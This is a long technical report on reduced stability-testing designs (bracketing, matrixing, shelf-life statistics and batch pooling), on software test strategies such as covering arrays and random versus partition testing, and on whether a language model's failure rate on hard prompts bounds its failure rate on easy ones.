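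Bracketing gives the manufacturer some chance to discover that its understanding is wrong. If it expects the large bottle to be the least stable and the small one turns out worse, the results contradict the prediction. A study of only one presentation allows no such comparison. In the moisture example, good results for the small bottle would look the same whether or not the medium bottle was worse. The manufacturer could choose the right bottle by calculating the moisture per tablet, so the new option of testing one presentation can be safer than a bracket chosen by bottle size, but only if the calculation is right.

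The draft sets no numerical test for "well understood" or "predictable". Ermer raised a similar objection to the draft's decision tree for extending a shelf life beyond the data, which refers to "little or no" change and variability without giving a threshold. He also called the idea of no variability scientifically unsound. But he thought the draft needed few corrections overall, and he counted the reduced protocols among the places where it gives companies more flexibility. Mohamed Ghorab of Parexel, which runs drug trials and advises on regulation, called the revision a "huge transformation" and a one-stop shop, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2025).

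Regulators can now implement the final Q1 in their own regions, and the move from Q1D will probably be uneven. ICH finished Q1D in February 2002. The European guideline came into operation that August, while FDA published its version in January 2003, according to its Federal Register notice of the new draft (2025). Some authorities adopted the old series only recently. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026), which lists the series, took effect in May 2026.

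A company starting a three-year study in December 2026 may therefore see the rules change in some of its markets before the study ends. A conventional bracket for a tablet is fairly safe because the draft left the main conditions for using one almost unchanged. Testing only the worst-case presentation is riskier because a regulator that still uses Q1D may ask for data on the others, and without stored samples the company would have to start again.

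## Matrixing: rotating which combinations are tested

In matrixing, the laboratory tests every strength and every bottle, but only some of them at each time point, whereas in bracketing it never tests the middle bottle. The manufacturer does not have to know which configuration is the worst, because it uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results.

For a quantity such as drug content, the model is usually a straight line:

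content = A + B × time + measurement error

A is the starting content and B is the slope, the change per month. The 27 combinations of batch, strength and bottle in ICH's example could have 27 different slopes. Matrixing needs fewer, because it supposes that each factor makes its own separate contribution:

B = b₀ + b(batch) + b(strength) + b(bottle)

With three levels per factor, this equation has only seven numbers to estimate. If nobody tested the 50 mg tablet in the large bottle at month 9, the missing result can be estimated from that combination's other results and those of neighbouring combinations. The equation leaves out interactions, such as a bottle that harms one strength but not another.

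Matrixing would have caught the moisture problem in the previous section, where the medium bottle was the worst of three. The laboratory would have tested that bottle at least at the start, 12 months and 36 months, and its tablets would have been over the limit by month 36.

### Building the design

The rules come from the European Medicines Agency's text of Q1D. The 2025 draft of its replacement, Q1, kept the matrixing tables. The manufacturer tests every selected combination at the first and last time points. If the regulator will decide before the study ends, the manufacturer also tests them all at 12 months or at the last time point before submitting its application. Each combination needs at least three time points in the first year, including the start. A straight line can always be drawn through two points, so a third is needed to show whether the results depart from it.

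Within those limits, the design should be balanced, with each combination tested about equally often. ICH gives this "one-half" design for a product in two strengths, where T marks a test:

| Strength and batch | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1, batch 1 | T | T | | T | T | | T | T |
| Strength 1, batch 2 | T | T | | T | T | T | | T |
| Strength 1, batch 3 | T | | T | | T | T | | T |
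| Strength 2, batch 1 | T | | T | | T | | T | T |
| Strength 2, batch 2 | T | T | | T | T | T | | T |
| Strength 2, batch 3 | T | | T | | T | | T | T |

The full design has 48 tests, and the 18 at 0, 12 and 36 months must be kept. The matrixed design drops half of the other 30, which saves 15 tests, or 31%. A "one-third" design drops a third of the 30 and saves 10 tests, or 21%. Munden pointed out that swapping the tested and untested cells of the one-third design, except at 0, 12 and 36 months, gives a two-thirds design that saves 42%. Some batches in that design have only four tests, but every batch still has three in the first year.

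For three strengths and three bottles, ICH uses three schedules. T1 leaves out month 3, T2 leaves out months 6 and 18, and T3 leaves out months 9 and 24. You can reproduce ICH's table by numbering the batches, strengths and bottles from 1 to 3 and adding the three numbers for each combination. Combinations that total 3, 6 or 9 get T1, those that total 4 or 7 get T2, and those that total 5 or 8 get T3. Each batch, strength and bottle then gets each schedule three times. The schedules contain 7, 6 and 6 tests, and nine combinations follow each, which makes 171 tests instead of 216.

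ICH's other design for this product also matrixes the factors. It drops nine of the 27 combinations altogether, chosen so that each pairing of strength and bottle keeps two of its three batches. That leaves 114 tests.

| Design | Tests | Strength–bottle pairings with data |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 216 | 9 |
| Matrixing on time points | 171 | 9 |
| Matrixing on time points and factors | 114 | 9, with two batches each |
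| Bracketing | 96 | 4 |
| Bracketing, with time points matrixed | 76 | 4 |

Matrixing takes 18 more tests than bracketing but gives the manufacturer data on all nine pairings instead of four. The last design combines the two methods and needs the fewest tests, but it depends on the assumptions of both, and ICH asks manufacturers to justify the combination carefully.

ICH allows more variation in formulation for matrixing than for bracketing because the laboratory tests every strength. A manufacturer can matrix across strengths with different inactive ingredients, or across different kinds of container, if it has supporting data. According to FDA's text, the draft of Q1 adds biological products in different concentrations, fill volumes and syringe sizes.

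Other rules limit the savings. Each storage condition needs its own matrix. A matrix can't split the tests by measuring drug content in one sample and impurities in another, although one attribute may have a lighter schedule than another. Munden would accept a heavy reduction in testing for a stable drug with a reproducible content test, and a light one or none for an impurity that is hard to measure and may be increasing. In practice, he usually gave all tests the same schedule. Under accelerated storage, at high temperature and humidity, each combination needs at least three time points, so a six-month study with tests at 0, 3 and 6 months can't skip any. Munden preferred full testing under accelerated storage anyway, because it gives early warning.

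He had submitted many reduced designs without resistance, and some regulators asked him why more companies did not use matrixing. The FDA seemed reluctant to accept it for inhalers, although other authorities had accepted it.

### From measurements to a shelf life

*Drug Shelf-Life Estimation* (Shao and Chow, 2001) defines shelf life by the average of a characteristic such as potency, so an individual tablet can be below the limit while the average is still above it.

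FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004), the American text of the ICH guideline on analysing these studies, explains how to estimate that time. The analyst fits a line to the measurements and calculates a 95% confidence limit for the average at each moment. The shelf life can run to the point where that limit meets the specification. For drug content that falls over time, the lower limit at month x is

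a + bx − k s √(1/n + (x − m)² / S)

Here a and b are the fitted starting value and slope, s is the scatter of the results around the line, n is the number of tests and m is their average month. S measures the spread of the test times and is the sum of (t − m)² over all tests at times t. The multiplier k comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when fewer tests are used to estimate the scatter.

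Suppose an invented batch starts at 100% of the labelled content and loses 0.125% a month, with a lower specification of 95%. The line reaches 95% at 40 months. With eight tests and a scatter of 0.5%, k is 1.94 and the lower confidence limit reaches 95% at 34.2 months, so uncertainty shortens the shelf life by almost six months.

Most companies apply for approval before the study ends, so they have to extend the line past the data. In one of FDA's examples, a product has 12 months of data, the confidence limit meets the specification at 30 months, and the company proposes a shelf life of 24 months. For medicines kept at room temperature, the guideline limits the shelf life to twice the period covered by data, and to no more than 12 months beyond that period, even when a statistical analysis and the other data support the extension.

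The method needs measurements that change in a regular way. FDA excludes microbiological results and qualitative ones, such as those from a visual check. The catheters at the start of this report have the same problem if their tests give only a pass or a fail, because a line can't be fitted to those results. A manufacturer that skips testing a size at month 24 would then have to argue that a catheter that passes at 36 months would also have passed earlier.

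### What a missing time point costs

The standard error of the slope, which measures its uncertainty, is the scatter divided by √S. With tests at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months, the average month is 13.5 and S is 1,008. Month 36 alone contributes 506, while month 12 contributes about 2. Tests near the average month therefore do little to reduce the standard error.

| Months tested | Tests | S | Increase in standard error of the slope |
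|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 8 | 1,008 | |
| All but 3 (schedule T1) | 7 | 882 | 7% |
| All but 6 and 18 (T2) | 6 | 930 | 4% |
| All but 9 and 24 (T3) | 6 | 872 | 8% |
| Only 0, 3, 12 and 36 | 4 | 799 | 12% |
| All but 36 | 7 | 429 | 53% |

Schedule T2 cuts the number of tests by a quarter and makes the slope estimate only 4% less certain. Omitting just the month 36 test makes it 53% less certain, which is why the guideline calls for full testing at the end of the study.

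Reduced testing affects the shelf life slightly more than the slope, because it also makes the height of the line and the scatter less certain. For the invented batch, k rises from 1.94 to 2.13 under schedule T2, and the confidence limit reaches 95% at 33.5 months instead of 34.2. ICH says that matrixing on time points alone often detects differences in the rate of change about as well as a full design, because every combination is still tested at the first and last time points and the change is assumed to be linear.

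If the change is not linear, the middle time points matter more because they show the curve. When the analyst adds a time-squared term to the model, testing only at 0, 3, 12 and 36 months gives that term a standard error 49% higher than testing at all eight time points. The same reduction raises the standard error of a straight line's slope by only 12%. A heavily matrixed study can therefore estimate a straight line's slope precisely even when a straight line is the wrong model.

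The error is most dangerous when the company extends the line beyond its data. Suppose a tablet's loss grows with the square of time, perhaps because a protective ingredient gradually runs out, and reaches 1.5% at 12 months. It will reach 5% at about 22 months. A straight line fitted to the first year's results predicts a loss of only 2.8% at 24 months, so a 24-month shelf life looks safe. Even without matrixing, the bend would be hard to see in the first year, because at month 6 the true loss differs from the line by only about 0.2%, less than half of a 0.5% scatter. FDA wants companies to confirm any extended shelf life with later data, since the first year's results can't show the shape of the curve after that year.

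FDA's guideline treats a constant rate of change as a reasonable assumption for drug content, breakdown products and preservatives in long-term storage, but doesn't make that general assumption for acidity or for how fast a tablet dissolves. If the rate isn't constant, the analyst can transform the data or fit a curve. The draft of Q1 also discusses changes that start fast and then slow down. A straight line may be acceptable if it gives a shorter shelf life than the true curve would, but results from after the change has levelled off can flatten the line and make the estimated shelf life too long.

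### When to pool the batches

With three batches, the analyst can fit a separate line to each and use the shortest shelf life, or combine the data and fit one line. Combining the data gives a narrower confidence interval and usually a longer shelf life. If every batch supports the proposed shelf life on its own, FDA generally sees no need to combine them.

Otherwise, the analyst first tests whether the batches have the same slope. If the test finds a difference, the analyst fits a separate line to each batch and applies the shortest resulting shelf life to all of them. If it doesn't, the analyst tests whether the starting values are the same, and combines the batches fully only if that test finds no difference either.

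The table shows the effect on the invented tablet if all three batches give the same fitted line, which starts at 100% and falls by 0.125% a month. In the matrixed study, one batch follows schedule T1, one T2 and one T3, so there are 19 tests instead of 24. The figures are the number of months until the confidence limit reaches 95%.

| Scatter and analysis | Full design | Matrixed |
|---|---|---|
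| Scatter 0.5%, separate lines, shortest batch | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Scatter 0.5%, batches combined | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| Scatter 1%, separate lines, shortest batch | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Scatter 1%, batches combined | 34.1 | 33.8 |

Matrixing shortens the shelf life this manufacturer can claim by a month at most. Being allowed to combine the batches adds two to four months, and at the lower scatter it determines whether the label can say 36 months. Scatter matters as much as combining the batches. ICH considers matrixing appropriate when earlier data vary little, asks for a statistical justification when they vary moderately, and rules it out when they vary a lot.

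A manufacturer therefore gains when the test finds no difference, and a small, noisy study is the least likely to find one. Statisticians usually test at the 0.05 significance level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. For comparing batches, FDA recommends 0.25 instead, to compensate for the low power of a typical stability study, where power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At that level, the slope test will wrongly separate three identical batches one time in four. The draft of Q1 links the level to the number of batches, with 0.25 for three and lower levels for more.

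For differences between strengths or containers, FDA recommends the usual significance level of 0.05, which is less cautious, even though these factors define the product family. FDA also allows the manufacturer to decide in advance how large a difference in slope is acceptable and then show that the real difference is smaller. Under this approach, a small or noisy study would count against combining the data, because it could not show that the slopes are close.

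### Differences that the study misses

Statisticians worked on these designs before ICH wrote its rules. Nordbrock (1992) proposed testing planned fractions of the combinations and compared the power of various designs in *Statistical comparison of stability study designs*. The terms were not yet settled, and Nordbrock's example of a "matrix design" is testing only the smallest and largest bottles, which ICH now calls bracketing.

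*Regulatory, Design, and Analysis Aspects of Complex Stability Studies* (Fairweather, Kelly and Lin, 1995) extended the principles of FDA's 1987 stability guideline to products with several strengths or similar packages. At the time, FDA's recommended procedure for estimating shelf life covered only one strength in one package, so a company had to analyse every combination separately. *Shelf-life estimation for multifactor stability studies* (Chen, Ahn and Tsong, 1997) generalised this procedure, evaluated the new version by computer simulation, and applied it to data from five batches in two packages. FDA's 2004 guideline cites both papers for its method of testing slopes and starting values across several factors.

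An analyst can directly calculate the power of ICH's two-strength designs. Suppose one strength loses 0.085% of its content a month and the other 0.145%, with a scatter of 1%. The analyst fits a separate starting value to each of the six batches and one slope to each strength, then tests whether the two slopes differ.

| Design | Tests | Chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level | At the 0.25 level |
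|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 48 | 62% | 88% |
| One-third | 38 | 57% | 85% |
| One-half | 33 | 54% | 83% |
| Two-thirds | 28 | 50% | 81% |
| Two batches of each strength, at every time point | 32 | 45% | 77% |

The full design already has low power at the level FDA recommends for strengths. Dropping time points reduces power only moderately, while dropping batches reduces it more. The last design has almost as many tests as the one-half design but less power, because it omits two whole lines, including their valuable tests at month 36. ICH likewise warns that matrixing on factors other than time generally gives a less precise and shorter shelf life, and may lack the power to detect some effects.

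If the analyst misses a difference in slope, the later test of starting values may still prevent the strengths from being combined, because lines that start together and then diverge also differ in their average level. If that test also fails to detect a difference, the combined line falls by about 0.115% a month and its confidence limit reaches 95% at around 37 months. The company could then put 36 months on both labels, even though the average content of the weaker strength falls below 95% after 34.5 months.

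More tests would reduce this risk, and the company can calculate by how much before the study starts. Munden addressed the opposite problem, when the reduced data do not support the shelf life the company wants, and suggested running extra analyses at the last time point. The statistical treatment should allow for them. Two more independent results at month 36 would raise S for schedule T2 from 930 to 1,656 and cut the standard error of the slope by 25%. Repeated analyses of the same few tablets achieve less, because they average out instrument error but not the differences between tablets. Adding tests only after a disappointing result also gives the company a second chance to pass, so it is better to set the rule for extra tests in the protocol.

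Interactions are harder to deal with. The covering arrays that software testers use are designed to include chosen combinations of settings, but a matrixing design can leave a combination out and let the model predict its result. Suppose a company sells two strengths of a tablet in a bottle and in a blister pack, and tests three of the four pairings:

| Strength | Monthly loss in the bottle | Monthly loss in the blister |
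|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| High | 0.07% | Not tested |

The blister adds 0.03% to the low strength's monthly loss, so the model predicts a monthly loss of 0.10% for the high strength in the blister. At that rate, the tablet would take 50 months to lose 5%. But if the high-strength tablet contains an ingredient that reacts with moisture, and the blister lets in more moisture than the bottle, the real loss might be 0.20% a month, and the tablet would last only 25 months. The three tested pairings fit the model perfectly, and testing thousands more tablets in those pairings would not reveal the error.

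ICH's design with 114 tests avoids this gap because it tests every pairing of strength and bottle. It leaves out some batches of each pairing, so it cannot show every way a bottle's effect on a strength might vary from batch to batch. FDA acknowledges that it is usually impossible to test statistically whether such higher-order interactions are negligible. It recommends matrixing only when supporting data make it reasonable to assume that they are very small. Like the dominance assumption, this assumption depends on knowledge of the product.

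A few well-placed tests can check the prediction for a missing pairing. Suppose the company stores one batch of the high-strength tablet in the blister and tests it at 0, 12 and 24 months. With a scatter of 0.5%, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.03% a month, small enough to distinguish a loss of 0.20% a month from the predicted 0.10%. If the loss were really 0.20% a month, the tablets would be down to about 95.2% at month 24 instead of the predicted 97.6%, and the company would find out about a month before the average fell below the limit.

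## What software testing learned about targeted and random tests

A tester can bracket a 100 ml bottle with a 15 ml bottle and a 500 ml one, but many software settings, such as the choice of web browser, have no order and therefore no extremes to test. Even when a setting is a number, a program can switch to different code at any value, so correct results at both ends of a range are weak evidence about the middle. Software testers therefore found other ways to shrink the full design. They also argued for decades about whether tests aimed at likely faults are better than tests drawn at random.

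### Every pair of settings in a few tests

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. Stronger versions include every triple, or every combination of four or more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give the small example of a system with three on–off switches:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
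|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The table covers all four combinations of positions for every pair of the three switches in four tests instead of eight. If the system fails whenever switches 1 and 3 are both on, test 3 exposes the fault. If it fails only when all three are on, all four tests pass.

A covering array relies on the assumption that each fault is triggered by a few particular settings, whatever the other settings are. Unlike matrixing, it does not predict results for the combinations it leaves out.

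The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. Another example in the guide is an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. That makes 72 platforms, the same as the number of sizes in the catheter family, and ten tests cover every pair. At least nine tests are needed, because the operating systems and databases form nine pairs and each test contains only one of them. With 34 on–off switches there are about 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches.

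For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n. The number therefore rises slowly as factors are added, but going from pairs to triples multiplies it by about v.

### How many settings it takes to trigger a failure

Researchers studied past failures to find out whether covering pairs is enough. Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined US medical device recalls from 1983 to 1997 that manufacturers attributed to software. They could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 reports were detailed enough to show which conditions triggered the failure.

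In one report, a single condition, the use of old electrodes, made a device show the wrong kind of warning. In another, a ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four: a patient had requested a dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

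Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, did the same for 329 error reports from a large scientific database NASA was developing. They compared the results with the recalls and with bug reports for a web browser and a web server. The table gives the cumulative share of failures, as listed in the 2010 guide.

| Settings needed, at most | Recalled medical devices | NASA database | Web browser | Web server |
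|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 68% | 29% | 42% |
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| 6 | | | 100% | 100% |

Testing every pair of settings would thus have been enough for 97% of the recalls but only 70% of the server's failures. No failure in the four sets needed more than six settings. One or two settings were enough to trigger a larger share of the failures in the recalled devices than in any of the systems under development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected faults in products already on sale to be harder to trigger, since the easily triggered ones should have been fixed.

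The figures may overstate how well covering arrays work. The count excludes two-thirds of the 342 recalls because their reports lacked detail, often giving the cause only as "software error". A manufacturer can more easily explain a failure with one trigger than one with five, so the missing recalls may be the more complicated ones. Faults that need many settings are also less likely to be discovered. A covering array contains only the factors that the tester listed, so it would have exposed the electrode fault only if the tester had included the age of the electrodes.

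Kuhn and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study of planning software for a NASA spacecraft. Testing all pairs of settings found more than 80% of two classes of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for very strong assurance, but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

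Companies have adopted the method mainly to save work. In a trial of eight projects at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, the method cut testing costs by about 20% and improved test coverage by 20% to 50%, according to *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016). Neither figure measures how often the finished software failed.

### Why a covering array gives no failure rate

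The percentages in the table are shares of known failures. If 97% of failures need at most two settings, a tester has good reason to try every pair, but the figure does not measure how often those pairs occur in use. A fault that needs four settings can be more serious than a fault that needs one, if the four are the factory defaults and nobody uses the one.

In the three-switch example, if the system fails only when all three switches are on, all four tests pass. The system then fails as often as users have all three on. That could be 1% of the time or 90%, and the test record would be the same.

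A failed test is no more informative about the failure rate. If the system fails whenever switches 1 and 3 are both on, one test in four fails, because the array was built to contain that pair exactly once. The result would still be 25% however rarely users turned on both switches.

The success-run formula doesn't help either. If ten randomly drawn platforms all passed, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would be 26%. But the formula doesn't apply to the ten platforms in the covering array, because they were chosen to cover the pairs rather than drawn at random.

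Random tests also cover many combinations by chance. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed a covering array of 151 tests to include every triple. The same number of random tests included 90% of the triples, but it took 914 random tests to include them all. A covering array is much more efficient for complete coverage. The advantage is smaller if the goal is to find some faults, and in one comparison that the guide cites, arrays covering all pairs detected slightly fewer failures than the same number of random tests.

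### Partition testing against random testing

In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and picks at least one test from each. The classes might be based on the program's functions, the paths through its code, or the parts that worry the programmer. In the debate over partition and random testing, random testing means drawing tests from all inputs without regard to classes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the debate to two books of the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, and the other recommended it for a program's final testing.

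In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes. They compared partition testing, which ran one test per class, with the same number of random tests. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing found a failure only slightly more often. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if dividing the inputs took a lot of work.

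This surprised people, because partition testing uses knowledge of the program and random testing uses almost none. An invented example shows how both can come out ahead. A program has 1,000 equally likely inputs, and ten of them fail. The tester suspects a class of 100 inputs and can afford ten tests. If a fraction p of all inputs fail, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

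With two classes that fail at rates p₁ and p₂ and receive n₁ and n₂ tests, the probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂

| How the ten tests are divided | Chance of finding a failure if all ten failing inputs are in the suspect class | If all ten are among the other 900 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the classes | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 suspect, 5 other | 41% | 5.4% |
| 9 suspect, 1 other | 61% | 1.1% |
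| 1 suspect, 9 other | 10% | 9.6% |

When the tests are divided equally, partition testing is four times as likely as random testing to find a failure if the suspicion is right, but only a little more than half as likely if it is wrong. Concentrating nine tests on the suspect class increases both the gain and the loss.

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) compared partition and random testing mathematically, where earlier work had used simulation. According to Chen and colleagues, they found that partition testing does well when some class has a high concentration of failing inputs, but can do many times worse than random testing when the classes are poorly chosen. Weyuker and Jeng also proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests.

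Chen and Yu later extended this to classes of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size, as in the last row of the table. Their proof uses the fact that under proportional allocation, the chance that all n tests pass is the nth power of the geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, weighted by size. For random testing, it is the nth power of their weighted arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. The gain is modest because a tester who allocates tests this way does not try to guess where the faults are.

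Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reran Duran and Ntafos's simulations with many other values. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing, except when they made the classes with high failure rates less likely to be hit by a random test. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely, and that dividing the inputs by function or code path achieves little by itself.

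They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, that someone changed late in the project, or that make a designer uneasy. This resembles worst-case selection in medical devices, but the consequences of a wrong choice differ. A software tester who suspects the wrong routine loses some chance of finding a fault, while a device maker that picks the wrong worst case has an unsupported claim about the whole family.

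Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect, and showed how methods from experimental design could improve it. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* later examined how much of the advantage of systematic testing remains after counting the time spent analysing the program. In the example above, even if the suspicion is correct, 53 random tests would match the ten tests divided equally between the classes. If a computer can generate and check random tests with almost no time or effort, the tester may do better to run more of them.

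### Removing faults and measuring reliability

These studies scored a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, objected that finding a failure matters only if fixing it makes the program better in use. They compared "debug testing", in which the tester looks for faults to remove, with "operational testing", in which the tester draws inputs from the usage distribution and waits for failures to appear. Their measure was how reliable the program is after the programmer fixes the faults the tests exposed.

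Suppose a program has two faults. Fault A causes a failure in 1% of uses and fault B in 0.001%. A debug test, built from unusual inputs, has a 0.5% chance of triggering A and a 20% chance of triggering B. Assume each fix works and breaks nothing else.

| 100 tests | Chance of seeing a failure | Average failure rate in use after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | 1.00% |
| Operational testing | 63% | 0.37% |
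| Debug testing | Nearly 100% | 0.61% |

Debug testing almost always finds a failure, but usually the one that hardly matters. Operational testing finds faults in proportion to how often users would meet them. If the debug tests triggered fault A 5% of the time instead, they would reduce the failure rate to about 0.006%, far lower than operational testing would. Frankl and colleagues likewise found no simple answer to which method is better, since each was superior in special cases.

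Cleanroom, a development method that relies on formal methods and statistical testing, generally omitted debug testing. The testing author Boris Beizer accused Cleanroom of leading to false confidence. According to Frankl and colleagues, experienced developers of software such as flight controls were "profoundly disturbed" by the idea of giving up debug testing.

For measuring reliability, the answer is much clearer. Let u(x) be the share of use that falls on input x, as before, q(x) the probability that a test uses x, and p(x) the probability that the program fails on x. The failure rate in use and the expected failure rate in testing are

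Σ u(x) p(x) and Σ q(x) p(x)

The tester doesn't know p(x), so the two rates have to agree wherever the faults may be. If the program fails on only one input x, the rates are u(x) and q(x), which agree only if q(x) = u(x). Since the fault could be on any input, the tests have to follow the usage distribution everywhere. A tester who used a different but known distribution could correct for it by reweighting the results, but that estimate is indirect, and reweighting is impossible for inputs that the tests could never include.

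The success-run formula works for programs as it does for catheters, provided the tests are drawn from the usage distribution. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that showing a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. One test in each of 100 classes, even if those 100 tests were as good as a random sample, would support only a rate below about 1 in 25. They added that choosing the classes cleverly does not make up for the difference.

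They were especially suspicious of release tests assembled from old debugging tests. Once the programmer has fixed the faults that those tests exposed, the tests will pass, and there is no reason to think they still represent anything. A growing collection of such passed tests shows that old faults have not come back, but it can't be used to estimate how many faults remain.

Chen and colleagues point out that operational testing is difficult because the usage distribution of a new product may be unknown, can change, and differs between customers. A failure rate measured for one hospital's use of an infusion pump may be wrong for another hospital. Operational tests are also unlikely to trigger a rare catastrophe. If a fatal combination occurs once in ten million uses, 4.6 million random tests have a 63% chance of missing it. Hamlet and Taylor considered partition testing the only way to address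 such failures, for instance with tests based on an analysis of how the catastrophe could happen.

Many projects therefore need both kinds of test. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo combined the two to raise a program's reliability in operation (*Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, 2013). A team that also wants to state a failure rate has to keep the two sets of results separate, because 1,000 debug passes and 1,000 operational passes are not a random sample of 2,000.

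### Covering arrays for a trained model

Testers can use a covering array on a machine learning system if they can describe its inputs by a few factors. Suppose a car maker wants to test software that recognises road signs in photographs. It lists three kinds of weather, three levels of light, two distances, two types of road, and clean or dirty signs. That makes 72 conditions, and the array used for the 72 computer platforms would need ten photographs to cover every pair of values.

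Ten photographs would be too few, because the listed conditions do not fully determine the result. In a conventional program, a fault that depends on two listed settings appears every time they occur together. But a recogniser may misread only 5% of the signs photographed at night in snow, perhaps because of a shadow or a tree in the background. A single photograph would have a 95% chance of missing that weakness. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the car maker would need 59 photographs with that pair of conditions, or up to 590 for the whole array.

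The evidence that failures depend on only a few settings may not apply to neural networks either. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives one possible explanation for that evidence, which is that programs rarely base decisions on many variables at once. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network recognises a sign by combining thousands of pixel values, not through such statements, so there is less reason to expect two or three named conditions to explain its errors.

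The argument about usage, by contrast, applies unchanged to trained models. Frankl and colleagues assumed a program that always gives the same result for the same input, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model that samples its answers can fail on a prompt one time in ten, which makes p(x) 0.1 for that prompt in the two sums above. Test prompts must still follow the usage distribution for the failure rate in testing to match the rate in use for every possible pattern of failures.

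## Whether AI prompts can be ranked by difficulty

A developer uses worst-case selection when it tests a language model on a hard-prompt set, a collection of inputs that it expects to cause failures or has seen cause them. To extend a passing result to other prompts, the developer needs the dominance assumption, which here means that the model fails no more often on any prompt a user might send than on the hard ones.

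In the device examples, this assumption was most credible when engineers knew how the devices could fail, only a few factors differed across the family, and performance changed smoothly with those factors. Even where performance did not simply rise or fall, as with heating in an MRI scanner, engineers could use physics to predict roughly where the peak would be.

Nobody has an equation that predicts, from a prompt's text, how often a language model will fail on it. Developers therefore rank prompts by proxies for what causes failure, such as how hard people find the prompts, how often other models fail on them, or which skills they seem to require.

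### Errors on questions that people find easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether the difficulty of a question for people is a guide to its difficulty for AI models. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions, and reformatting information. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by estimating the percentage of people who would fail it, and calibrated the scores with a survey. They used 15 phrasings for each kind of task.

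In nearly every case, models did worse as difficulty rose, so the ranking was right on average. But models still made errors on the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of them correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it came close to an error-free range only on science questions. Zhou and colleagues described models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed on prompts like "Add 3913 and 92".

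An average trend is weaker than dominance, because a low average failure rate can hide an easy question that a model always gets wrong.

Those models are now outdated, and the study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, but these anecdotes do not show how often such failures occur.

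Errors on easy questions have since become much rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a family counted only if a model solved all four variants in repeated attempts, the average for the five fell to 85.8%, so a typical top model made at least one error in about 19 of the 136 families. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them every time.

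Kelly and colleagues looked for prompts that cause failures, so these figures do not show how often models fail on easy prompts in general. They built each family from a seed prompt on which at least one of five models made an error in four attempts. This filter is mild, because a prompt that each of the five models failed 3% of the time would still produce an error in the 20 attempts, and so pass, 46% of the time. The exam therefore probably contains many prompts that models rarely fail.

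Kelly and colleagues contrast such errors with recent advances in mathematics made with AI, such as formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This contrast alone does not refute dominance, because the same models may fail on research mathematics far more than 4% of the time. But if a developer shows that a model fails on less than 1% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, that result does not bound the model's failure rate on the pictures of mugs.

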